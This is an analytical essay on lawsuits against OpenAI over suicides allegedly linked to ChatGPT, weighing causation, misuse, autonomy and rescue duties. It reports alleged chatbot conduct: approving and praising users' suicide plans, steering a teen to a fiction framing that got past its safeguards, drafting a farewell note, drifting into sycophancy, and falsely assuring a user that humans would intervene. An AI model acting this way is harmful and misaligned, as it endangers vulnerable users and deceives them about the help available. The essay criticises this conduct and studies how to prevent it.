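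In most civil cases in California, a family has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and conduct usually fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it. If Adam already had the facts from a website, ChatGPT's general answers may have made little difference. But no website told him that his own preparations were good enough or asked him to keep his plan hidden from his family.

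The best evidence that Raine's death was not inevitable is what he wrote about staying alive. He said he was afraid of the afterlife, held on to a little hope, and wanted someone to find him out. He had also named 1 August as the date, and he died sixteen weeks before it. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT's replies brought the death forward, but it suggests that there was still time for something to change his mind. Most people who consider suicide never die by it, and someone who has been at risk for five years has survived that long despite the risk.

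OpenAI could also argue, as Michelle Carter's lawyers did about Conrad Roy, that the death was a free choice that broke the causal link. Courts have traditionally accepted this argument, except when the defendant's wrongful conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse, or when the defendant had taken on the task of preventing the suicide, as a psychiatric ward does. The Massachusetts court rejected it for a different reason, that Carter had overpowered Roy's will.

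None of the quoted messages resembles Carter's instruction to go back. The judge who convicted her found that weeks of help with planning had not caused Roy's death, and much of what ChatGPT allegedly did for Adam was help with planning. If a civil court reasoned the same way, OpenAI would have a good defence to a large part of the case. But the judge was applying the criminal standard of proof, and his case involved two teenagers rather than a company selling a product to the public.

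Adam's careful planning doesn't show that he chose freely, even though he thought about the timing and how his parents would feel. A depressed person can reason carefully from a false belief that nothing will improve, and Adam was reasoning with a chatbot that tended to agree with him. The more a conversation has strengthened the belief behind a choice, the less a participant in it can disclaim responsibility by saying the choice was someone else's.

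There is a simpler reason the defence fails for the technical answers. ChatGPT should withhold them from a suicidal user because he may act on them. If he does, OpenAI cannot treat his act as an unrelated event that removes its responsibility, because then the duty would not apply in exactly the cases it exists for. This argument is weaker for a vague or gloomy reply, because it is much less clear what the user might do with one.

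### The misuse defence

OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT. Its terms of use forbid using the service for suicide or self-harm, and it says he got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as claiming to be building a character.

A manufacturer has a much weaker defence when a customer's misuse of its product was predictable than when it was bizarre. A company that makes chairs knows that people will stand on them, so it should build them to take the weight. The question for OpenAI is whether it could foresee that a suicidal teenager would ask ChatGPT about suicide and make up an excuse when it did not readily answer.

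OpenAI plainly could have foreseen this use, and the fact that its terms forbid it is evidence that it did. For about two years, the company had been training its models to withhold self-harm instructions. Pretending to write fiction is one of the most familiar ways to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and the lawyers allege that ChatGPT pointed Adam to it by saying that it could help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". If so, the safeguard was weak, because ChatGPT itself told him how to get past it.

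The excuse about a character also explains only some of ChatGPT's answers. According to the complaint, Adam dropped any pretence on the last night, and ChatGPT thanked him for "being real about it", then confirmed that his preparations could work.

The defence would be stronger if an adult with a new account and no history of distress had asked a technical question and falsely said it was for a thriller. ChatGPT would have no way to tell, and refusing everyone who writes about death would fail many honest writers. But Adam's account held months of messages about wanting to die, and a later cover story should count less the more a user has already disclosed.

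Terms of use can settle questions of payment or ownership between a customer and a company. They do little for a person in crisis, who is unlikely to read them and who breaks the rule against self-harm just by being suicidal. Minors can also usually cancel their contracts. A company cannot use its terms to shift its duty to be careful onto the user.

### What Adam could be responsible for

A 16-year-old is a moral agent. Adam could be responsible for saying there was a character when he knew there wasn't, as any teenager can be for a lie. He also chose what to hide from his parents. Treating him only as an object that ChatGPT acted on would leave out his own efforts to be found.

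But being responsible for a lie doesn't make someone responsible for everything that follows from it. People in a suicidal crisis often hide their intentions, so a safeguard for suicidal people has to allow for that. In Gary Watson's terms, Adam had an excuse and not an exemption. People could expect honesty from him in general, but distress and a wish not to be stopped made honesty much harder that night. The law treats carelessness in a similar way, usually comparing a child with a reasonable child of the same age and experience.

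As Kiener's view implies, OpenAI's moral responsibility would not shrink to match any share of the fault that a court assigned to Adam. A court may divide damages by percentage because it has to arrive at a sum, but the reasons ChatGPT should not have approved of the plan are the same whether or not Adam lied in an earlier chat. Adam also had no forward-looking duty to make the product safe for people like himself, a duty that fell on OpenAI and, to a lesser degree, on the executives who decided when to release it.

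Adam's parents are in much the same position as Sewell Setzer's. They had little reason to be alarmed by a chatbot their son used for homework. Adam told ChatGPT that he had tried to let his mother see an injury and that she had said nothing, but she may not have noticed it, and he had told only ChatGPT what it meant.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The Raines are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. They also rely on section 401 of the California Penal Code.

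In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raines' case with eleven others against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the preliminary stages of similar suits from different counties, but each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused the cases until the new judge was in place, which delayed any argument over whether the claims were legally valid.

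Seven of the other plaintiffs had asked for coordination. Their request covered eight cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Others concern delusions and psychological harm.

Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In August 2026 he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families maintain that it is a product, while OpenAI maintains that it is a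 service, in which case strict product liability does not apply.

Earlier rulings differ on whether software counts as a product under liability law. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned its design, and McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see her ruling as part of a shift in how courts think about software. A California state court held that social media platforms are not products for this purpose, but it let the negligence claims proceed, finding that neither federal immunity for online platforms nor the First Amendment barred them. If Schulman followed that example, the Raines would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. That would be harder, but winning would be stronger evidence that OpenAI was to blame.

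William Orrick, a federal judge in San Francisco, has refused to throw out all of a related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Hagens Berman. The case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A separate suit by a bank acting for the mother's estate is one of the coordinated cases. Orrick's decision does not bind Schulman and, like Conway's, does not settle any of the facts.

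On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

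A false advertising claim avoids much of what makes the Raines' case difficult. A state can generally win by proving that the company misled people, without showing which reply led to which death or whether the person chose freely. The states' examples of harm include promoting suicide, assisting with it and failing to discourage it. Any of these could make a promise of safety untrue, so the courts may decide the state cases without ruling on which of them ChatGPT did in Adam's case.

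## Zane Shamblin and Mathias Habib: when agreement or philosophical talk becomes encouragement

Much of the Raines' case concerns practical help and advice about concealment. Zane Shamblin, 23, and Mathias Habib, 15, also died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, but their families mainly object to replies that are harder to classify. ChatGPT allegedly praised Shamblin for a decision he had already announced and discussed philosophy with Habib for three months. In their published accounts, neither family claims that ChatGPT proposed suicide.

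### Shamblin's last conversation

Shamblin had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University. He began using ChatGPT for coursework in 2023, and by July 2025 he was talking to AI programs from late morning until three in the morning. His parents sued OpenAI that November. The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026) gives their account, which no court has tested. Outsiders can check it more easily than the Raines' account because the lawyers attached a transcript of the last conversation and CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of the chats for a report carried by KTVZ.

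The conversation began at about 11:35 p.m. on 24 July and lasted more than four and a half hours. Shamblin told ChatGPT that he meant to end his life that night, had written a note and was drinking. ChatGPT answered that it would stay with him. It then complimented the note, called him strong and told him that a childhood pet would be waiting for him. About two hours before he died, it wrote, "You're not rushing. You're just ready."

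The chatbot also asked him whether he was ready or wanted to "coast with me just a little longer". Both options ended in his death, and the second only delayed it. The offer might look like an attempt to keep him talking, which can save a life, but a crisis counsellor who keeps someone talking uses the time to get them to safety.

Shamblin gave ChatGPT at least two chances to discourage him from suicide. He wrote that he would miss his younger brother's graduation, and it replied that this was not failure, "it's just timing". Later he asked himself why he was stalling, and it assured him that he wasn't.

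By the lawyers' count, ChatGPT told Shamblin five times that it loved him and mentioned the 988 crisis line once. The mention came in the last 17 minutes, and NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son’s Suicide* (2025) also reports that it came late. It was in one of five messages promising that a human would take over, but no human did. Shamblin had little reason to believe these messages, because when he received a similar one weeks earlier and asked whether ChatGPT could really do that, it said it couldn't. After the five messages, ChatGPT's final reply approved of what he was about to do.

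Tech Justice Law, which also represents the parents, says ChatGPT gave Shamblin detailed instructions too. The complaint quotes none in its account of that night, so the case depends much more on ChatGPT's approval than Adam Raine's case does.

### Approving a decision already made

OpenAI could argue that Shamblin had made up his mind before the chat began, so the chatbot's approval changed nothing. On this view, encouraging someone means moving them towards an act, which is impossible if they have already decided on it.

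But people can encourage someone who has already made up their mind. Spectators cheering in the last miles of a marathon didn't give the runner the idea of running it, but they still encourage her, because she could stop at any moment and has to keep deciding to go on. Shamblin was in that position for more than four hours. The Minnesota Supreme Court defined encouraging as giving courage, confidence or hope, which fits what ChatGPT allegedly did for him.

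Praise also makes it harder to turn back. If ChatGPT tells a man that he is strong for keeping to his plan, he may feel that going home would mean he is not strong. Michelle Carter put similar pressure on Conrad Roy, though by reproaching him, when she accused him of not being serious about suicide.

Approval can encourage a suicidal person if their decision might otherwise weaken, and research suggests that this is true of most suicidal people. In *Definition of Suicide* (1985), the psychologist Edwin Shneidman listed ambivalence among the features common to nearly all suicides: the person wants to die and at the same time wants someone to step in. The wish to die also changes quickly in strength. In *Examination of real-time fluctuations in suicidal ideation and its risk factors* (2017), Kleiman and colleagues asked people who had recently attempted suicide or were in hospital for suicidal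 thoughts to rate those thoughts several times a day. More than a quarter of the ratings differed markedly from the same person's rating a few hours before.

Most people who come close to suicide do not later die by it. *Where Are They Now?* (Seiden, 1978) traced 515 people who had been stopped from ending their lives, some of them decades earlier, and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed studies of people who had harmed themselves and found that about 2% died by suicide within a year and about 7% over nine years or more.

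These figures show that a company should expect most users who say they have decided on suicide to change their minds, so a chatbot that treats every such decision as final will usually be wrong. The figures can't show that Shamblin would have changed his mind. Follow-up studies leave out people who died on their first attempt, and some of them may have wavered less. Shamblin also wasn't acting on a sudden impulse, since by early June he had thought about suicide every day for about two months.

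The evidence also undermines the claim that ChatGPT only respected Shamblin's choice. He wanted to die, but he also wanted to see his brother graduate. When ChatGPT answered that the graduation was a matter of timing, it supported the first wish over the second. Someone who respected him would have taken both wishes seriously and asked about his brother.

### The case from autonomy

Autonomy, a person's authority over their own life, is a better defence for a chatbot that does not argue with its user. Shamblin was an adult, and suicide is not a crime. The Stoics thought that a wise person could have good reason to end their life, and David Hume argued that suicide need not violate any duty to God, to other people or to oneself. Philosophers who defend rational suicide usually have in mind someone who sees their situation accurately and acts on values they would keep after careful thought.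 The standard example is a person close to death from an incurable illness. That person may want to think aloud with someone who doesn't panic, and a chatbot that answers only with a phone number doesn't offer that.

Intervening has risks too. In June 2025 Shamblin stopped answering his family, and his parents could see that his phone hadn't moved for days, so they asked the police to check on him. He was wearing headphones and didn't hear the officers, who broke down his door. His parents acted reasonably, but a person who fears a visit like that may stop confiding in anyone.

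Even writers who accept rational suicide set conditions that Shamblin's situation did not meet. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto defended a right to suicide in 1972, but only for people who had assessed their lives realistically and felt very little ambivalence. The philosopher Richard Brandt also thought suicide could be rational, but he warned that depression distorts people's view of their future and advised them to put off the decision while depressed. Shamblin was depressed and had been drinking. One of his main worries was that, two months after graduating, he had not applied for jobs.

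ChatGPT also could not judge whether Shamblin had the capacity to make such a decision. A clinician assessing capacity checks whether the person can understand and weigh the relevant facts. The clinician can see the person, talk to relatives and come back when the person is sober. California's End of Life Option Act, which applies only to terminally ill adults, requires two physicians to assess the patient. ChatGPT had only what Shamblin typed, and much of that was reason to doubt that his decision was a considered one.

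A friend on the telephone cannot assess capacity either, and friends often talk about death. But a friend who hears at two in the morning that someone means to die that night should not approve. Future programs may judge capacity better than a tired doctor does. That would weaken this objection but not remove it, because assisted dying laws also rely on more than one opinion and on the passing of time.

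The argument from autonomy mostly shows that other people should not interfere with a person's choice, not that they should approve of it. Shamblin would have had the same choices if ChatGPT had withheld its approval, but nobody can correct a mistaken approval once the person has acted on it. A chatbot can therefore discuss suicide with an adult, and take the adult's reasons seriously, without endorsing the act. A hard case remains when a dying patient qualifies for lawful assistance and asks the chatbot to say that the decision is a good one. The chatbot could answer that the decision belongs to the patient, and help with what to tell the family.

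None of this would justify approving of suicide to a 15-year-old, since defenders of rational suicide have competent adults in mind.

### Mathias Habib's philosophy lessons

Habib, who lived in Rabieh, Lebanon, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. He died on 22 April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe him as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems, and say that police investigated and found no family or emotional cause for his death.

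According to Focal News's summary of the suit, the conversations changed once he brought up a book on Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT allegedly acted as a philosophy mentor and raised existential ideas without his asking. The Egyptian newspaper Youm7's *تفاصيل دعوى ضد OpenAI.. فى لبنان بعد أن تسبب ChatGPT في وفاة* (2026) dates the change to January 2026 and lists Nietzsche, Camus, Epicurus, Schopenhauer and nihilism, the view that life has no meaning or value, among the subjects. The family alleges that ChatGPT also described suicide as calm and dignified.

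At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, Habib asked ChatGPT directly whether he should end his life. According to Youm7, it replied about six minutes later with a phrase that presented suicide as real freedom. Chatbots normally answer within seconds, so there may have been other messages in between. The phrase is also public only in translation. The full log should show whether ChatGPT was answering his question. If it was, it approved of suicide to a child who had asked for advice, and we don't need a subtle theory of encouragement to condemn that. On the day he died, he allegedly told ChatGPT that he wanted posts to appear after his death, and it helped him schedule them.

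The months of philosophical conversation are harder to judge. Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) that ChatGPT made his son believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. He counted 32 uses of "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek word for a life that goes well, in three sessions. The count is weak evidence by itself, because a good tutor on Aristotle might use those words as often.

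### When philosophy presses a conclusion

Teenagers read Camus at school, and nobody accuses their teachers of encouraging suicide. Camus begins *The Myth of Sisyphus* by asking whether life is worth living, and answers that people should go on living without false comfort. Schopenhauer thought that life was mostly suffering but regarded suicide as a mistake. Nietzsche wanted to overcome nihilism. Epicurus taught that death is nothing to fear, and criticized people who said it would be better never to have been born. Seneca defended a right to end one's life, but he also wrote that he wanted to die when he was young and ill, and stayed alive for his father's sake.

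An honest tutor would have told Habib all this. His lawyers allege that the conversations convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. Most of these philosophers would reject that conclusion, so if ChatGPT drew it from them, it left out a great deal. Focal News reports that ChatGPT romanticised Seneca's death by saying it happened in "classic Stoic fashion". Someone who had read Seneca could as easily have told Habib about Seneca's father.

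Philosophical talk becomes a problem when reply after reply moves towards the same conclusion and none gives the other side. A reviewer who saw only one gloomy reply about Schopenhauer would have no reason to object, because in most settings it is harmless. Courthouse News reports that in another suit against OpenAI, Austin Gray's mother alleges that ChatGPT turned his favourite childhood book, *Goodnight Moon*, into a nihilistic philosophy, although he had told it that he did not want to die. The book contains no argument for nihilism, so any such argument must have come from the conversation.

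It also matters whether a statement is general or about the user. A student can dispute a claim about a philosopher, such as "Schopenhauer thought that life contains more pain than pleasure," but a 15-year-old may have no idea how to dispute a prediction like "Someone like you will always suffer." Charbel Habib's complaint is that his son came away with this kind of personal belief.

But a book can be personal in tone and argue hard for one view without encouraging any particular reader to die, because its author doesn't know who is reading. Knowing who is listening therefore matters most. The family alleges that OpenAI's system knew Habib's age, and from 30 March the chat contained his question about ending his life. After that, even a fair summary of Stoic views on death was a reply to someone who might act on it. A teacher whose pupil asked that question would stop discussing philosophy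 and talk with the pupil about how they were doing.

Refusing to discuss Camus with anyone under 18 would be a poor response, because many teenagers think about death without being in danger, and some find relief in learning that others have thought about it before them. ChatGPT could have continued discussing Camus until Habib's question, provided that it explained both the problem Camus raised and his answer to it.

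### From small agreements to approval

Shamblin's earlier chats show how a model can gradually come to approve of suicide. On 2 June 2025 he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, and it answered that it was glad he was still there. It mentioned a crisis line twice in almost four hours. A week later he felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, and ChatGPT told him that he didn't owe anyone his presence. On 21 June he didn't answer a call from his father, and ChatGPT described this as a "power move".

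Five days later he wrote that being cut off was making his decisions lock into place. ChatGPT agreed and described a stage when panic gives way to calm inevitability. It had first sided with him against a phone call, and was now treating his movement towards death as unstoppable. Its approval of his plan on the night of 24 July was consistent with weeks of earlier replies.

A model's earlier replies shape its next one, so once it has taken the user's side several times, it is less likely to suddenly disagree. If the user's despair is getting worse, a sycophantic model ends up endorsing darker things. Each reply is only slightly worse than the one before, so a safeguard that scores messages one at a time may miss a change that would be obvious to someone comparing the first reply with the last.

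The lawyers chose which messages to quote, and some of them do not fit this pattern. On 4 July ChatGPT offered to help him write a short message to his family, though it also called his isolation a "lifeboat". His depression was deepening for other reasons too, so the chats may have followed his decline as well as hastened it. That is a reason to be cautious about what the chats caused, but it hardly excuses the replies, because a confidant who gets gloomier whenever a depressed person does is dangerous to that person.

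The same habit appears in conversations that aren't about suicide. *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* (Olson, 2025) describes how ChatGPT praised Jacob Irwin's theory of faster-than-light travel as one of the most robust ever proposed, whereas a physicist would have told him what was wrong with it. Irwin, who is also suing, says the flattery helped push him into a psychotic episode.

### Who answers for a trait that comes from training

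Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that would praise a suicidal man for keeping to his plan. The model picked up the trait in training, where thousands of people's ratings rewarded flattery. OpenAI is more to blame than those people, because each of them judged only a few answers and could not have foreseen the result. OpenAI decided whether to collect the ratings, how much weight to give them and whether to release the model. A school that paid its teachers according to their pupils' ratings should expect marks to go up, and OpenAI should likewise have expected its model to learn to flatter.

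OpenAI also knew about the problem before Shamblin died. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released the update because other tests looked good. Plaintiffs in the suits filed that November allege that OpenAI had released GPT-4o itself despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025).

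Withdrawing the update counts in OpenAI's favour, since it found a fault and acted within days. But Shamblin's last conversation was three months later, and the transcript suggests that the model was still far too agreeable. By then OpenAI could not claim ignorance of the trait or its cause, so it could argue only that it had taken reasonable steps to limit it. A court would need to see OpenAI's tests to judge that.

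Shamblin also influenced ChatGPT's manner by writing to it in slang and jokes, which it answered in kind. He had a degree in computer science and understood better than most users that he was talking to software. But setting a friendly tone didn't mean he had chosen a chatbot that would approve of everything, and he had no control over how the company had trained the model. In January 2024, an earlier version had also been informal with him, and it had encouraged him to see a therapist.

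Habib died eight months after OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that the company has since said it is training ChatGPT to notice "subtle or evolving cues", which is the right kind of remedy for a danger that builds up slowly. Naharnet's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI launched a version for users aged 13 to 17 with tighter restrictions on content about suicide and self-harm. Those restrictions should catch a question like the one Habib asked on 30 March, but they may not catch the preceding weeks of conversation about Marcus Aurelius.

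## Sophie Rottenberg and Joshua Enneking: whether a chatbot owes more than not encouraging

A chatbot could avoid every reply that the Shamblin and Habib families complain of and still leave a suicidal user without human help. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT that she planned to kill herself. It urged her to get help, but nobody else learned of the plan. Joshua Enneking, 26, allegedly learned from ChatGPT which messages would bring a person into the conversation. He sent such messages, but nobody joined. Both died by suicide in 2025. Their cases raise the question of whether a chatbot has a positive duty to help.

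### Rottenberg and "Harry"

Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst between jobs, had moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. She had ChatGPT play a therapist called Harry, using instructions shared on Reddit. Her best friend found the conversations in July 2025, five months after Rottenberg died. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about them in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025).

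Around early November 2024, Rottenberg wrote that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but didn't want to because it would destroy her family. Harry urged her to reach out to someone right away. At other times it recommended professional support, a list of emergency contacts and limiting her access to things she might use to harm herself. She answered that she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist and did not plan to tell anyone.

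According to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple*, Sophie Rottenberg had instructed Harry not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private. Harry recommended a professional anyway, which was right. It kept her secret because it had no way of telling anyone.

Harry went beyond staying passive when it helped Sophie with her farewell note. Reiley writes that her daughter asked it to improve the note. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), whose reporter had the nearly 1,800-page log, says that Harry twice refused to write the note, then wrote it when she asked a third time. In both accounts, Harry ended up treating her death as settled, as ChatGPT allegedly did when it offered to help Adam Raine with a letter.

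Reiley does not accuse Harry of killing her daughter, and she and her husband chose not to sue. She complains that Harry made it easier for Sophie to hide how unwell she was. She believes that without Harry, Sophie would have let more slip to her friend, her therapist or her parents. That is possible, but Sophie was deeply ashamed of being unwell, and people who hide suicidal thoughts from a therapist may hide them from everybody. She did tell her parents in December that she was suicidal, while assuring them that it would pass. They did not know that she had a plan with a date, which she had told Harry.

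The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's requests and not to her state of mind. Whiteside would have started with the suicidal thoughts, asking when they had come that day and what had happened just before. She would also have asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist, and helped her find a way to do it. A chatbot can do all of this without alerting anyone, so much of the positive duty raises no privacy problem.

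### Easy rescue

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Obviously you should wade in, even though it will muddy your clothes. Singer explained this by the principle that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Many people find that too demanding, because it seems to require giving away most of what we own. Under T. M. Scanlon's less demanding principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, if you can do so with only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Scanlon argues that nobody could reasonably reject a rule that requires so little of the rescuer and matters so much to the person in trouble.

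The company is the rescuer here, because a program that is not a moral agent has no duties. Having the chatbot ask a few good questions costs the company almost nothing, but having people read conversations costs more. NPR calculates from OpenAI's figures that more than 1.35 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 225,000 hours a week, or about 5,600 full-time staff. That would be expensive, but not ruinous for a company with 900 million weekly users.

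However, if ease of rescue were enough to create a duty, an email provider would have to scan its customers' drafts for farewell letters, and few people think it must. The difference is partly that ChatGPT answers messages, remembers them and asks how the user is feeling, whereas an email provider carries them between people. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that companies design such chatbots to seem humanlike and to keep people engaged. A business that benefits from inviting people to confide in it has less claim to be a bystander. The common law has similarly long required innkeepers and railways to give reasonable aid to guests and passengers in danger, though it does not require this of strangers.

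Being the only one who knows also strengthens the duty. If twenty people are standing around the pond, each may hope that a better swimmer will go in. If only one person has seen the child, that person cannot leave the rescue to someone else. Rottenberg had told Harry that nobody else knew. Whether OpenAI knew this is a separate question, as Adam Raine's case showed, but the company had at least built a product that received the information and could have recognised what it meant.

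### Enneking and the broken assurance

Enneking's mother, Karen, sued OpenAI in November 2025. Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others*, published by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family, gives the fullest account of the alleged exchange. Enneking asked what kind of message would lead to human review. ChatGPT answered that it would alert the authorities to "imminent plans" that came "with specifics". On the night he died, he told ChatGPT each time he completed a step.

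Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by lawyers on the case, says that Joshua Enneking spent hours doing exactly what ChatGPT had indicated would bring someone to save him, and that no system of human review existed. The Florida Attorney General (2026) repeats the allegation in the state's own suit against OpenAI. These accounts rely on his mother's complaint, so they do not corroborate one another. They also allege that ChatGPT insulted him and gave him practical help with his plan, which goes beyond a failure to act. If those allegations are true, OpenAI helped create the danger and therefore had a duty to rescue him, as Michelle Carter did in her case.

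The assurance would matter even without them. If someone on the shore shouts to a struggling swimmer that the lifeguard is coming when nobody has called one, the swimmer may stop shouting to the other people on the beach. Like a bystander who says nothing, the person who shouted has failed to help, but they have also taken away a reason to seek help elsewhere.

Scanlon's account of promising explains what is wrong here without requiring that the chatbot meant to promise anything. He thinks people must take due care not to give others reasonable but false expectations when relying on those expectations could cause serious loss. Someone who has led another person to rely on such an expectation, even through negligence, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, either by keeping to what they said or by warning the person in time. A company can fail in both duties through a chatbot that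 has no intentions.

OpenAI's policy appears to have differed from what ChatGPT allegedly described. In late August 2025, the month Enneking died, the company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The policy is defensible, but the chatbot needed to tell a user in danger about it when he asked.

Someone might ask what triggers an alarm either to set it off or to avoid it. But if Enneking had wanted to avoid it, he would have had good reason to keep the specifics to himself. He shared them, which supports the lawyers' view that he wanted someone to come, though he may simply have had no one else to tell. It should be possible to tell from the log which explanation is more likely. Even if he hoped for rescue, his family would still need to show that he relied on the assurance, for instance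 by not calling anyone else.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had been negligent. Its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. OpenAI might offer a similar excuse, that everyone knows chatbots make things up. ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a customer service desk, so users should check what it says about history or tax. But OpenAI knows what happens to the messages users send it, and users have no good way to check.

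Under the American doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who takes on a task needed for another person's safety must do it with reasonable care, and may be liable if the person relied on them or if careless help increased the danger. Courts disagree about whether words alone count as taking on the task. Tech Justice Law does not list this claim in its summary of Enneking's case, but the same lawyers plead it separately in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), on behalf of a man who survived a suicide attempt.

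### Therapists, pastors, volunteers and friends

Reiley points out that a human therapist who heard what Harry heard might have arranged inpatient treatment, and that most therapists work under rules that limit confidentiality. The best-known source of those rules is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a case about murder. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police.

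States have since adopted different rules. California's legislature limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. The Supreme Court of Texas refused in 1999 to adopt a duty to warn, while Washington's extended the duty in 2016 to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named. The widow suing over the Florida State University shooting seeks a duty close to the one in Tarasoff. According to PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she argues that ChatGPT should have told someone that police might need to investigate.

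Suicide is different because the person in danger is the one confiding. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend Tarasoff to a psychiatrist who had not told a young woman's parents that she was suicidal. The judges feared that a duty to disclose would undermine treatment. They accepted that a psychiatrist must take reasonable care to prevent a patient's suicide, but telling the family is only one way to do that. Federal health privacy rules allow, but do not require, a clinician to alert someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat. The law on suicide therefore leaves therapists more discretion than the phrase "mandatory reporting" suggests.

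*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is closer to Harry's case. Kenneth Nally, 24, was counselled by pastors at his church. While he was in hospital after a suicide attempt, he told two of them he was sorry it had failed. They told nobody, because they assumed the staff knew how he felt. He died by suicide soon after leaving hospital, and his parents sued. The Supreme Court of California ruled that counsellors who are not therapists have no legal duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional, and that knowing about the danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. The court worried that liability would discourage people from offering counsel, and noted that the legislature had deliberately exempted clergy from licensing.

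The decision binds the San Francisco judge who is handling the coordinated cases, so it is obviously useful to OpenAI. But its reasoning applies poorly to a company. A pastor who fears a lawsuit may stop seeing troubled parishioners, but a company that earns money from conversation will probably keep offering it. The more realistic risk is that a company at risk of being sued would make its chatbot end any conversation that mentions suicide. A court could avoid that by requiring reasonable care in the conversation instead of a particular result.

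Volunteers on crisis lines work under stricter expectations than Nally's pastors, although most are not clinicians either. They ask directly about suicide, find out how immediate the danger is and try to agree with the caller on a way to stay safe. Counsellors on the 988 line may send emergency services without the caller's consent if they believe the danger is imminent and nothing else has worked. The federal agency that oversees the line has said that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by transgender people, does not call emergency services without consent, because many of its callers fear the police.

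| Role | Once someone mentions suicide | Telling others without consent | How a chatbot differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Must assess the risk and take reasonable care | Usually allowed if the danger is serious and imminent | Has no licence and cannot examine or admit anyone |
| Pastor, as in *Nally* | Has no legal duty in California, even to refer | Decides for himself | A company sells the conversation |
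| Crisis-line volunteer | Asks directly and plans for safety | A last resort on 988; never on Trans Lifeline | The user may have come for help with homework |
| Friend | Has a moral duty to stay and find help | Decides case by case | A friend can visit and may know the family |

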